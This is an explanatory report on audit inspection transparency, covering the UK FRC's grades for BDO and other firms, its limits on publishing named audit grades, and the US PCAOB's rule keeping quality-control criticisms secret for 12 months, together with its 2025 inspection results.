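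The 2025/26 grades are almost no evidence of how BDO responded to its 2024/25 results, which the FRC (2025) announced on 15 July 2025. Companies on London's main market must publish audited accounts within four months of their year-end, so BDO had already finished nearly all the audits that would be inspected in the 2025/26 cycle by the time of the announcement. The grades could, however, reflect its response to the 38% result published in July 2024. The satisfactory share in 2025/26 was no higher than the year before, but a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of 14.

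The FRC published a result of 44% for Forvis Mazars in July 2024 and one of at least 90% a year later. Bad publicity from the first result probably explains little of the improvement, because the second came from audits of financial years that ended between June 2023 and March 2024, and the firm had done most of that work before the first was published. If pressure from the FRC helped, it must have been mainly private, since firms receive the findings on each audit before the FRC publishes any totals. Chance and earlier investment by the firm are other possible explanations.

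### Whether clients left

BDO kept growing through several years of poor results, although losing clients might be expected to be the main harm from publication. Its audit fees rose from £324 million in 2022 to £433 million in 2024, including an increase from £43 million to £59 million in fees from public interest entities. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) reports that BDO has 24 clients in the FTSE 250, the group of listed companies just below the hundred largest, compared with two clients ten years earlier.

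BDO might have grown faster with better grades, so its growth does not prove that clients ignore them. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) reports that the four largest firms lost more than half of their UK-listed audit clients over 20 years as they concentrated on the largest companies. The smaller companies they gave up needed new auditors, and BDO was one of the few firms big enough to take many of them. This shift may also have lowered BDO's grades, if the companies that moved to it were harder to audit than the ones the largest firms kept.

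BDO has lost or given up at least two audits since July 2026, but neither case is good evidence that clients are reacting to the grades. The shipbroker Braemar replaced BDO with a smaller firm, MHA, in October after a tender, according to Investegate's *CHANGE OF AUDITOR*. Braemar's announcement thanked BDO and did not mention audit quality. The FRC does not publish separate results for MHA, so Braemar probably did not choose it for better published grades. Investegate's *Change of Adviser* reports that BDO resigned as auditor of a company that finances schools in North Lanarkshire, after reassessing the risk of the work.

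The clearest sign of an unhappy client comes from Deloitte, whose own accounts BDO audits. In September 2026, *Big Four giant raises concerns over its own auditor BDO* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that Deloitte had told BDO its audit quality was not good enough and urged it to improve. The report relied on one unnamed source, and both firms declined to comment. Deloitte could have formed its opinion from the published results, its own experience as a client, or both. The article did not suggest that Deloitte planned to change its auditor.

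## What the UK regulator still keeps private

The FRC updates its public list of inspected audits every quarter, so a shareholder can check whether inspectors have looked at their company's audit. But the FRC sends the grade only to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee.

The law requires the FRC to publish its findings in aggregate, but its reports on individual audits are confidential. It needs the consent of both the audit firm and the audited company to publish one in any form, so it could not simply add the grades of individual audits to its public reports. For the same reason, it removes the names when it describes particular cases. The *Key Findings and Good Practice Report*, for example, covers faults and good work at the twelve largest firms without identifying the companies.

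### The attempt to publish named grades

The FRC used to oppose publishing the grades. In November 2014 it rejected a call for companies to disclose them, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC rejects call for companies to publish audit inspection grade*. It wanted audit committees to report any significant findings but leave out the grade. It argued that readers might misunderstand how much the inspectors had covered or lose confidence in the company's accounts. It had designed the grades to help audit committees understand how serious a problem was, not to rate the accounts.

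Sir John Kingman disagreed, and his 2018 review recommended that the regulator work towards publishing every inspection report in full, including the grade. IAS Plus' *Publication of AQR reports* notes that he recognised this as a major step that would require great confidence in the inspections. He suggested publishing the reports without names in the meantime.

The FRC tried anonymising a sample of reports. It had to remove so much to disguise the companies that the results were "anodyne" and unlikely to be of much use to investors, according to *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2021), a white paper from BEIS, the government's business department. An account of how an auditor tested the value of one airline's planes, for example, is hard to disguise without removing the facts that make it informative.

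The FRC then planned to include names in what it published, but only with consent. BusinessLIVE's *UK financial watchdog set to publish audit quality grades* (2019) reported that a pilot would cover audits from March 2020 and name the auditor and the company if both agreed. The FRC said it would start with its 2020/21 inspection cycle. It designed a short template for summarising an inspection's key findings and giving an assessment of the audit's quality.

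The pilot may have produced some named summaries, but they did not become a regular part of the FRC's reporting. In May 2022 the FRC (2022) published key findings from the 2020/21 cycle without names, citing its legal duty of confidentiality. It does not appear to have published how many firms and companies it asked for consent, or how many refused.

By then the government had decided that the need for consent was an obstacle. In its 2021 white paper, it said it would change the law so that the regulator could publish reports on individual audits, in full or in summary, without anyone's permission. Safeguards would protect sensitive information about the companies.

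### The arguments for and against

The four largest audit firms, their smaller rivals and many companies opposed the plan, according to the UK government's response to the consultation, *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2022). They thought readers could easily misinterpret the reports, and pointed out that no other audit regulator published equivalent reports with the names left in. Some respondents also criticised the inspections for concentrating on particular areas of an audit instead of judging the whole.

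The government had also warned in its white paper that publishing inspection reports could make audits worse. The reports can contain commercial secrets or a company's legal advice, and companies might be less willing to give such information to their auditors if they feared it might become public.

Investors generally wanted more transparency, although some preferred that the FRC ask for consent first. Tax Research UK's *We need to know which audits are not up to scratch* (2021) argued that when the FRC reports serious failings, it should name the companies to protect the people who rely on those audits. The 2025/26 results show that the audits of three of the 116 organisations received the lowest grade, but investors cannot find out from the FRC which three.

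The objection about secrets applies mainly to full reports, since a grade alone reveals nothing about a company's business. But a grade alone is easier to misinterpret, because readers can't see from it what went wrong or how much it mattered. A short summary with a grade, like the FRC's template, would partly meet both objections. Somebody would still have to decide what to leave out, and several respondents to the consultation thought this would vary too much between cases for the law to define in advance.

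The firm-level results that the FRC already publishes can also be misinterpreted. But a newspaper that exaggerates a firm's poor results harms the firm that did the work, whereas investors who misread the grade of a named audit may sell shares in a company whose accounts were correct. That harm would be real, but nobody knows how large it would be, because no regulator has tried publishing grades for named audits. The lack of a foreign precedent is a reason to start cautiously, but it isn't evidence that publication does harm.

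In 2022 the government dropped the specific law and asked the FRC to keep seeking consent where possible, and to work with investors to make its published information more useful. The government accepted that relying on consent had a serious weakness, because a firm or company could refuse in order to suppress a bad result. So it planned to give the FRC's successor, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, a general power to publish. This would have let the new regulator release an inspection report without consent, but only in the public interest, after discussion with those affected, and as a last resort.

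### How consent works for company accounts

The FRC runs a similar scheme in which requiring consent seems to work fairly well. Besides inspecting audits, it reviews more than 200 sets of company accounts a year to check that they follow the reporting rules. In March 2021 it began to publish summaries of these reviews, again only if the company agreed (FRC, 2021).

Companies rarely refuse to let the FRC publish its review findings. Sharecast News' *Frasers Group stops FRC from publishing key findings of review* counted 14 refusals since the scheme began, or 4% of cases. Three involved the retailer Frasers or another company in its group. When a company withholds consent, the FRC records this in its public table, according to its *CRR Case Summaries and Entity-specific Press Notices*. A company that refuses therefore risks press coverage like that Frasers received.

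Audits are a harder case because two parties have to agree to publication instead of one, so either can block it. Reviews of company accounts also rely on documents the company has already published, whereas an audit file contains much that it has not. If the confidentiality rules allow the FRC to publish refusals for audits, doing so might still discourage firms from hiding poor grades.

### Grades that companies disclose themselves

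Investors can sometimes learn an audit's grade from the company's annual report, where some audit committees disclose that the FRC inspected the audit and what grade it gave. In 2022, the government said the FRC would strengthen its guidance on how committees should report inspection findings.

Voluntary disclosure is likely to favour good grades. A committee that chose the auditor, and perhaps recommended keeping it, has little reason to disclose that the auditor did poor work. Because the FRC lists the audits it inspected, an investor could take a committee's silence as a sign of a poor grade, but only if most committees with good grades disclose them.

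Suppose that 79% of inspected audits are satisfactory, as in 2025/26. Suppose also that 30% of the committees with a satisfactory grade disclose it, and that no committee with a poor grade does. If a company is on the FRC's list and its committee has disclosed nothing, the chance that its audit was satisfactory is:

(0.79 × 0.70) ÷ (0.79 × 0.70 + 0.21) ≈ 72%

The investor would have estimated a 79% chance of a satisfactory grade without looking at the annual report, so the committee's silence gives them very little information. If 90% of the committees with satisfactory grades disclosed them, the same calculation would give 27%, and silence would be a clear warning. Disclosure by only a few of these committees therefore does not help investors find the bad audits.

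### The end of the audit reform bill

The FRC's successor was never created, so nobody received the last-resort power to publish. City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* reported that the previous government shelved the legislation in November 2023 and that Labour revived it after taking office. Labour then abandoned it in January 2026. The business minister Blair McDougall called this a "difficult decision" in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to *Government kills off audit reform bill* (Hinks, 2026).

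According to Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms*, McDougall gave three reasons: the government wanted to promote growth and reduce the burden on companies, audit had improved since 2018, and Parliament was short of time. The improvement in audit is a fair argument against replacing the regulator but a weaker one against publishing grades, because investors in a badly audited company learn nothing about it from improvements in other companies' audits.

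The bill's end disappointed investors and accountants. Major investor groups warned that dropping it would damage audit quality and confidence in the market, according to Manifest. Alan Vallance, chief executive of the professional body ICAEW, said in its *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* that audit quality was "vastly improved" but that the FRC still needed all the tools to do its job.

The government still intends to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing" when Parliament has time. It has not said whether this would include a power to publish inspection reports on audits, which the FRC can still do only with consent from both the audit firm and the audited company. The government has also continued to drop parts of the original package. On 30 November, Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026) reported that actuaries,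 who calculate risks for pension schemes and insurers, would stay under a voluntary arrangement led by the FRC.

### The changes of March 2026

The FRC can change much of its approach without waiting for Parliament. It issued a discussion paper in August 2025, and on 24 March 2026 it announced a new way of supervising audit firms. The approach began in April, with a one-year phase-in at the twelve largest firms.

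The FRC now starts by assessing how much a firm matters to the market, based on its fees and on the number and kind of organisations it audits. It then assesses the risk that the firm will do poor audits or get into difficulty as a business. The second assessment depends largely on the FRC's confidence in the firm's quality management system. Every firm gets basic supervision, and the FRC adds more where it sees particular risks.

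Firms that consistently audit well will have fewer graded inspections. If the FRC trusts a firm's quality management system, it will also inspect that system less and look mainly at important changes to it.

The FRC used to aim to inspect every FTSE 350 company's audit at least once in five years. That would take an average of 70 inspections a year, or 60% of the number it carried out in 2025/26. Dropping the aim frees many inspections for riskier audits. But a FTSE 350 company's audit committee, which could once expect an independent report on its auditor's work every few years, may now wait much longer if that auditor has a good record.

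The FRC is adding three types of inspection that do not lead to a grade:

- follow-up inspections, which check whether a firm has fixed a problem that inspectors found earlier
- thematic inspections, which can examine one topic or procedure across several audits
- corroboratory inspections, which the FRC is piloting to see whether it can rely on a firm's own internal inspections

Ungraded inspections do not count towards a firm's published tally.

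In 2026 the FRC replaced its separate firm reports with shorter appendices to its annual review, which cover only the six largest firms individually. At the same time it introduced private "supervisor letters", which it will send every year to the twelve largest firms and to others where appropriate. In each letter, the FRC sets out the risks it considers most important at the firm and the supervision it plans. The firm's clients and their investors do not receive the letter.

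During the consultation, different groups had asked the FRC for different things, and none of them got everything it wanted.

| Group | What it asked for | What the FRC did |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firms | Accepted that public reporting was useful, but worried about their reputations and about journalists misinterpreting the results | Kept public reports on the six largest firms, but made them shorter |
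| Smaller audit firms | Requirements that suit their size, and no shift of inspections from the largest firms to them | Narrowed the scope of inspections at smaller firms |
| Users of audits | Independent inspections of audit files, clearer indicators of quality and more comparisons between firms | Kept graded inspections but reduced them at strong firms |
| Professional bodies | More emphasis on learning and cultural change than on grades | Added ungraded inspections and kept the grades |

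The new approach will give users fewer grades to compare, so they have some reason to feel that they fared worst. They still have the FRC's separate statistics on the firms, but the firms supply that data voluntarily.

### What the July 2026 review left out

The first annual review after the announcement gave little information about the six firms just below the largest six: Crowe, Grant Thornton, Johnston Carmichael, MHA, PKF Littlejohn and RSM. The FRC wrote that their quality management systems varied significantly and that some firms needed better plans for correcting their faults. It gave the details only to the firm concerned, so an audit committee choosing between RSM and Crowe, for example, could not learn from the review which had the weaker system.

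The grades are no more helpful, because the FRC combined the results of all the firms outside the largest six. It noted "considerable variation" between them. An average of 46% could include one firm whose inspected audits were all satisfactory and another whose audits all had serious faults.

Grant Thornton used to receive more public scrutiny. In 2019 the FRC published results for each of the seven largest firms, including Grant Thornton. The FRC had cut the number of individual reports to six before it changed its approach in 2026.

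Some of this may be temporary. The FRC began inspecting the six mid-sized firms' systems late in the 2025/26 cycle and had almost finished when it published the review. It described the details as "currently" private, and is considering publishing an individual appendix for each of the twelve largest firms in 2027. The FRC does only a few inspections at each mid-sized firm, so individual tallies would be very unreliable, but that doesn't justify withholding a description of what is wrong with a firm's system.

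The FRC's website also gives the number of firms with conditions or undertakings attached to their registrations. The FRC keeps most of the conditions private, so a reader can know that it has restricted some firms without knowing which ones or why.

A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that if clients and staff left as soon as they heard about a condition, the firm might be unable to pay for the improvements the FRC wanted. The FRC already worries that too few firms audit large companies. But an audit committee might hire a firm without knowing that the regulator has serious concerns about it, unless the firm chooses to mention them.

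### Better supervision or less transparency

The FRC wrote in July 2026, "We are not reducing our regulatory effort," and described the changes as a more targeted use of that effort. Its plans for the next cycle fit this description, since it will grade fewer audits at Deloitte and more than usual at BDO. Inspectors learn little from finding another good audit at a strong firm, and they might find a serious problem elsewhere.

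The emphasis on systems also has a sound basis, because a better system can improve audits that inspectors never open. The US regulator is moving towards inspecting systems too. An ungraded follow-up can show whether a firm has fixed a particular fault, which a new graded inspection might miss. Auditors may also discuss their mistakes more openly when the conversation doesn't affect a grade, although the FRC has not published evidence of this.

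But the FRC can improve its supervision while giving the public less information. Grades are the main results that outsiders can compare between firms and over time. The FRC's findings on systems are mostly descriptive, so it is hard to tell from them whether one firm is better than another, or whether a firm has improved since last year.

Fewer grades also make the tallies less reliable. Deloitte's 18 satisfactory audits out of 20 gave a 95% interval of 70% to 97%. If the FRC inspected only ten audits and found nine satisfactory, the share would still be 90%, but the interval would run from 60% to 98%. The small cut planned for Deloitte's next cycle would widen the interval much less. If the FRC kept cutting, the loss of reliability would become serious, and it would be greatest at the firms that audit most of Britain's largest companies. If audit quality at one of those firms began to fall,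 the public figures might not show it for several years.

The FRC would have other ways to notice, including its supervisors' regular contact with the firm, but outsiders would have to trust that it had noticed and acted. The CPIA welcomed the single annual review but asked the FRC to make the results of remediation more visible. It wanted firms to show that their audits had improved, not just report new training or guidance, and it suggested anonymised case studies of measures that later inspections showed had worked.

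The new follow-up inspections could supply some of this information. The FRC could publish how many earlier faults each firm had fixed, without grading the audits or naming the companies. The first counts would be very small, but they would show whether BDO is dealing with its recurring faults.

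## The US rule that keeps quality-control criticisms secret for 12 months

Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the PCAOB to publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls, which appear in Part II of an inspection report, if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report's date. Criticisms addressed in time stay secret permanently.

The restriction applies only to the Board. A firm can show its whole report to anyone it likes.

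### The parts of a report

The examples in the table come from the PCAOB's latest report on Deloitte's US firm, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), which has the usual structure. The US firm is legally separate from the British one.

| Part | What it covers | Public? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report | Yes | At "Issuer A", a consumer goods company, the firm tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the revenue |
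| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | Yes | Faults in communications with audit committees |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence | Yes | Financial relationships with companies the firm audits |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality controls | Not at first | Omitted from the public version |

Part II can explain the faults that appear in Part I. If three audit teams made the same mistake because the firm trains its staff badly, Part I.A would describe three separate cases and only Part II would give the common cause.

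The Board withholds more than the law requires. The Act protects only criticisms and potential defects, so the Board could describe how a firm's controls work, or praise the good ones. It described them in its first reports on the four largest firms in 2004, but then decided to leave the subject out of the public part. It feared that discussing the controls without the criticisms would give "a distorted and misleading impression". J. Robert Brown, the Board member who argued in 2020 for naming companies, thought the Board could overcome this problem and should reconsider.

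### From inspection to publication

In 2026 the staff of the PCAOB illustrated the process with the dates for a firm that they inspect every year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | The financial year covered by the audits ends |
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors examine the audits |
| 31 March 2026 | The Board dates its report, and the firm's 12 months begin |
| 30 June 2026 | Target for publishing Part I |
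| 31 March 2027 | Deadline for the firm to show that it has addressed the criticisms in Part II |
| 31 July to 31 December 2027 | Proposed target for the Board's decision |

The firm can find out how it is doing before the deadline. According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the staff expect a firm with annual inspections to send them a preliminary plan within 60 days of the report, and encourage other firms to send one within six months. After the deadline, the staff assess the firm's evidence and make a recommendation, and the Board then decides on each criticism separately.

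If the Board decides against a firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a private review. If the firm does not ask, or the SEC does not object, the Board reissues the original inspection report as an "expanded" report with the relevant criticisms restored. EY's US firm, then called Ernst & Young, chose not to seek SEC review of criticisms in a 2010 report. It instead asked the Board to attach the firm's own statement to the expanded version, and the Board agreed, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*.

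An expanded report may include only some of the original criticisms of the firm. If Part II contained five criticisms and the firm satisfied the Board on three, the Board would publish only the other two.

It may also describe problems that are several years old. The staff said the Board has made its decisions between four months and three years after the deadline. With the dates in the table, a three-year wait would mean a decision in March 2030, more than five years after the end of the financial year the inspectors examined. Even a four-month wait would be too long for many investors, because American companies with a December year-end usually hold their annual meetings in the spring. Their shareholders would already have voted on the auditor in 2026 and 2027 without knowing about the criticisms.

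### What counts as addressing a criticism

A firm can keep a criticism secret before it has finished fixing the problem. Under a policy the Board adopted in 2006, the firm must have found suitable steps and be "making reasonable progress in implementing those steps". The staff normally expect the firm to make the changes within 12 months. They accept a longer plan if the firm could not have finished sooner and can show what it has already done, for example with a project plan, a budget and evidence that its leaders approved the plan.

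The staff assess the firm's response against five criteria:

- **Change:** whether the firm is doing something different from before.
- **Relevance:** whether the step deals with the specific criticism.
- **Design:** whether the step is suitable and wide enough in scope.
- **Implementation:** how much of it the firm put into operation by the deadline.
- **Execution and effectiveness:** whether it has worked, or should work if there hasn't been time to tell.

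These criteria are reasonable for a large firm, which could not quickly replace a computer system or retrain thousands of auditors. But the Board often has to decide before anyone can know whether the repair worked, so its decision is partly a forecast.

### What satisfied the Board at 34 firms

In 2026 the PCAOB's staff reviewed past remediation decisions on 34 firms, 19 inspected annually and 15 inspected every three years. Their *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* found the same pattern at firms of all sizes. The Board tended to accept a combination of well-designed measures aimed at the cause of a problem, and to reject narrow measures, repeats of earlier ones, and claims without evidence.

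| Problem | What tended to satisfy the Board | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second partner before the firm signs | Hiring an experienced reviewer, using an outside partner, or reducing reviewers' workloads | Training that only two of the seven reviewing partners attended |
| Supervision of audit teams | Requiring partners to sign off the work at set points during the audit | New policies that teams did not follow |
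| Auditing estimates | New working papers that cover every type of estimate | A working paper for one type only |
| Testing a company's internal controls | New templates that prompt each required step, and training based on the firm's own past faults | Repeating a course without testing what staff had learned |
| Lack of due professional care | Training combined with new tools, monitoring and lighter workloads | An assertion that all staff exercise due care |

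Firms were much more likely to satisfy the Board on a first-time criticism. When a criticism recurred, the Board wanted a remedy substantially different from the previous one, and training alone was rarely enough. Vague diagnoses also led to weak remedies. A firm that blamed "lack of knowledge" usually responded with a general course, whereas a firm that found its teams had too little time for planning could change its timetables and staffing.

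The staff also found that a firm could satisfy the Board with strong, well-documented measures even if inspectors found the same kind of fault again, and could fail with poorly designed measures even if its later results were good. This makes some sense, because a few later inspections may go well or badly by chance. But it means the Board can keep a criticism secret permanently at a firm where the fault has already recurred.

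The analysis is better evidence of what the Board accepts than of what improves audits. The staff did not say how many decisions went each way or how they chose the firms. They already use change, relevance and design as criteria when they advise the Board, so it is unsurprising that firms with new, relevant and well-designed measures did better. The staff prepared the document for discussion, and the Board has not endorsed it.

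### The criticisms of Deloitte in 2011

On 17 October 2011 the Board published quality-control criticisms of one of the four largest firms for the first time. They came from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte's US firm, which mainly covered audits of 2006 accounts. Floyd Norris of the New York Times reported that the Board had harshly criticised 27 of the 61 audits it inspected, according to *Auditors' contribution to the fiscal crisis* (2011), a post on the blog Arun's Musings.

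The inspectors' main complaint was that Deloitte's auditors relied too much on what a company's managers told them. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms* quotes their finding that "in too many instances" the evidence for important parts of an audit consisted of the managers' views or their answers to questions. The areas affected included estimates, the value of investments and income tax. The inspectors thought part of the cause might be "a Firm culture that allows, or tolerates" audits without enough critical analysis. They acknowledged that Deloitte's leaders had accepted the need for change, but doubted whether the rest of its auditors had.

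The FRC found much the same faults at BDO in 2026. It published them within months of its inspection, whereas American investors waited about four years.

Deloitte had disputed the inspectors' findings since seeing a draft of the report. In April 2008 it told the Board that "reasonable judgments should not be second-guessed". In March 2009 it repeated the complaint in its response to the next inspection, two months before its 19 May deadline for dealing with the first set of criticisms. Francine McKenna recounts these exchanges in *Bankers, Beware of Auditors Who Blow Off Their Regulator* (American Banker) and describes Deloitte as playing "an unprecedented game of chicken" with the Board.

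When the criticisms came out, 29 months after the deadline, Deloitte was more conciliatory. Its chief executive, Joe Echevarria, said he had "complete confidence" in the firm's professionals and the quality of its audits. He agreed that there "were and always will be areas we can improve", and said the firm had been investing in improvements.

The PCAOB published its own explanation the same day, in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*. The statement described publication as a judgment about whether the firm had made enough effort and progress on particular criticisms in the 12 months after the report. The judgment did not compare Deloitte's controls with those of other firms or cover what Deloitte had done since the deadline.

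A shareholder reading the criticisms in October 2011 therefore learned that Deloitte had done too little by May 2009, but not whether its current audits were good. Some evidence suggested that the problems had lasted. McKenna noted that Deloitte's 2010 report on audit quality disclosed similar private criticisms from the Board after it inspected the firm's 2007 and 2008 audits.

In November 2013 the Board published a second set of criticisms of Deloitte. VCPost (2013) reported that this time the Board also credited the firm for its response to later inspections. Deloitte said that the Board's decisions on the later criticisms reflected "significant progress". Readers therefore learned about problems in old audits at the same time as they saw a sign that the firm had improved.

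### How often criticisms become public

The Board still publishes expanded reports from time to time. It released two on 1 September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026), 11 on 3 February 2025, and two on a single day in December 2023.

Delays were still long in the February 2025 batch. Nine of the 11 reports were on smaller or foreign firms, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* gives the original dates of those nine, which run from 28 February to 7 November 2022. The Board therefore published the criticisms 15 to 23 months after the firms' deadlines.

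The other two reports were on Deloitte and Grant Thornton, both for the fourth inspection year in a row. Deloitte's problem was that many of its staff did not report their personal investments to the firm, which needs the information to make sure they hold no forbidden stake in a company it audits. When Deloitte checked a sample of its people in 2020, 20% of the partners and principals and 33% of the managers and managing directors had left something out. Deloitte replied that it had begun "a multi-year journey" to improve its system, including technology to identify conflicts as they arise.

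Deloitte's four failures in a row are weaker evidence that the threat of publication does not work than they seem, because the inspection years overlap with the time firms have to make repairs. The Board dated its report on Deloitte's 2018 inspection 28 April 2020, which gave the firm until April 2021 to respond. The 2019 and 2020 inspection years had ended by then, so Deloitte had limited opportunity to learn from one failure before the next inspection. Still, the problem was in the firm's own records, and Deloitte could have started fixing it without waiting for the Board.

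The PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of all the firms that failed to satisfy the Board, but the Board does not appear to publish how many criticisms firms addressed in time. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how often a criticism in Part II becomes public. A short list could mean that firms usually fix the problems, or that the Board is easily satisfied.

### The case for secrecy

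The main argument for the rule is that it gives firms a reason to fix their quality-control problems. The PCAOB's *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms* (2006) announced the Board's first decisions on the four largest firms, whose responses it had accepted. In it, Bill Gradison, then the Board's acting chairman, said that Congress had expected firms to be "genuinely motivated by the prospect of keeping the Board's quality control criticisms confidential". He thought this early experience "generally validates" the approach.

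Under the present rule, a firm can avoid public embarrassment by fixing the problem within 12 months. If the Board published every criticism immediately, the firm would be embarrassed whether or not it fixed the problem. William McDonough, the Board's chairman in 2004, defended the 12 months on this ground. Accounting Today's *PCAOB discovers Big 4 deficiencies* reports him saying that a year was a short time for a firm of any size to improve enough to remove a negative comment, "so it puts a discipline on the firm".

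Another argument, which the audit firms' trade body made in court, is about candour. Deloitte & Touche made a related argument to the SEC in *PCAOB Proposed Rules on Inspections* (2004), writing that reviewing a draft report was useful "only if firms have the freedom to be candid in their responses". If a firm did not know which of its answers would be confidential, it might say nothing and leave the inspectors' mistakes uncorrected.

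In the same letter, Deloitte also objected on grounds of fairness. The Board's proposed rules would have let it publish criticisms 30 days after a firm appealed to the SEC, even if the SEC had not finished its review. Deloitte said this "could cause irreparable harm to a firm" that later won its appeal. This is a good point, because nobody can make readers forget a criticism that turns out to be wrong. The Board now waits for the outcome of the SEC's review. It is also fair to give some protection to firms that have fixed a fault, because clients might leave over a problem that no longer exists.

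### The case against

The obvious objection to the rule is that investors need to know about serious faults at the time. The blog post on the 2011 criticisms pointed out that auditors should have been examining banks' loan losses and mortgage investments carefully in the years before the financial crisis. Its answer to the question "So, why are we learning it only now?" was that the law protected "the public images of audit firms".

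Brown put the objection more generally in a statement on the PCAOB's quality-control standards: "Investors and the public cannot be assured of accountability for what they don't know." Under the 12-month rule, this applies most to the criticisms that firms address in time. An investor who relied on a 2024 audit might have lost money because of a weakness that the firm corrected in 2026, and would never find out that inspectors had identified it.

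If Congress changed the law, the Board could publish its criticism even after a firm had fixed the fault, along with an account of the fix. This would still be fair to the firm, because readers could judge it on its present condition. They could also see whether the Board had been too lenient. But publication would remove most of the reward for fixing the fault on time.

The rule strengthens firms' incentive to repair faults after an inspection, but it also weakens their incentive to prevent them. A firm that knows it can hide a weakness by correcting it within a year of the report has less to lose from allowing it in the first place. Research on publication is needed to determine which effect is larger.

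The argument that secrecy encourages firms to be candid is also weaker for faults that inspectors find themselves, because the law requires firms to open their records to the Board. Secrecy matters more for what a firm volunteers, such as its own view of why a partner missed an obvious problem. The FRC publishes its main findings on the quality management systems of the six largest British firms without a 12-month wait, so a regulator can evidently publish such findings and keep inspecting. It is unknown whether this makes British firms less open with their inspectors.

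Asking the auditor privately does not always work either. Some audit committees had said that their auditors refused to discuss inspection results or played down the bad ones (Tysiac, 2012, *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms*). Partly for that reason, the PCAOB suggested in 2012 that committees ask their auditors what changes they were making in response to Part II and whether the Board had reached a decision.

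In the *Briefing to the PCAOB* (2023), four members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group recommended that the Board publish each firm's inspection report before the companies it audits hold their shareholder votes on the auditor. They also suggested making auditors' working papers public after five or more years, so that auditors would know from the start that outsiders would eventually read them. These proposals concern inspections in general, and the Board could publish Part I sooner without any change in the law. For Part II, it could at least decide faster, since a firm that has failed to satisfy the Board by the deadline has no claim to another three years of secrecy while it waits for a decision.

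## The US regulator in 2026: much better results and a plan to grade audits

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest US audit firms. The reports mostly cover audits of 2024 accounts. At the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, the share of inspected audits with serious faults fell by more than half in one year. Eleven days later the PCAOB posted staff papers about a new kind of report, in which inspectors would grade each audit.

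The usual measure of an American firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits that appear in Part I.A of its inspection report. Part I.A lists audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table combines the PCAOB's figures with those in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
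|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

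The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in the 2022 inspections.

The remaining faults are familiar. In one case from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), a technology company had recorded no tax on some foreign profits because it planned to keep the money abroad. EY's team asked the managers about the plan but did nothing else to check it.

### Whether chance could explain the fall

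George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains all of the improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky blog in September 2026, he first rules out luck, and a simple significance test supports that conclusion.

Suppose that nothing changed between 2024 and 2025, so that an inspected audit was equally likely to have a serious fault in either year. Inspectors found such faults in 70 of the 511 Big Four audits they examined over the two years, or 13.7%. The standard error of the difference between the two years' rates is then:

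√(0.137 × 0.863 × (1/255 + 1/256)) ≈ 0.030

The standard error is 3.0 percentage points, and the difference was 11.8 points, or nearly four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 9,500 times. Kramer puts the odds at one in 14,000, and at one in 6,000 for EY's improvement alone. The exact figure depends on which version of the test is used, but chance is not a plausible explanation under any version.

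However, EY accounts for 15 of the 30 fewer faulty audits. The combined rate at the other three firms fell from 17% to 9%, and a change that large would happen by chance about one time in 50. That is much weaker evidence that something dramatic happened at all four firms at once.

Kramer also argues that the fall was too steep to be a continuation of the earlier improvement. Extending the trend from 2023 and 2024 would give a rate of about 14% in 2025, and starting the trend in 2022 would give 17%. But a trend drawn through two or three noisy results is uncertain. The gap between 14% and the actual 8% is about one standard error, so chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Chance would produce the gap between 17% and 8% only about one time in 40, if inspectors examined as many audits in 2022 as in 2023.

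The published figures give little sign that inspectors lowered the rate by choosing easier audits. In both 2024 and 2025 they chose 48 audits at each Big Four firm based on risk, 12 at random, and three or four for special topics. They also looked at much the same areas. At EY they examined revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found serious faults in nine, then examined it in 42 audits in 2025 and found faults in one.

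Serious faults also became rarer in audits that inspectors selected at random. Across the Big Four, 12 of these audits had serious faults in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025, even though inspectors selected more audits this way in the later years. A change in how inspectors identify risky audits could not have caused this drop. So the audits improved, the regulator judged them more leniently, or both.

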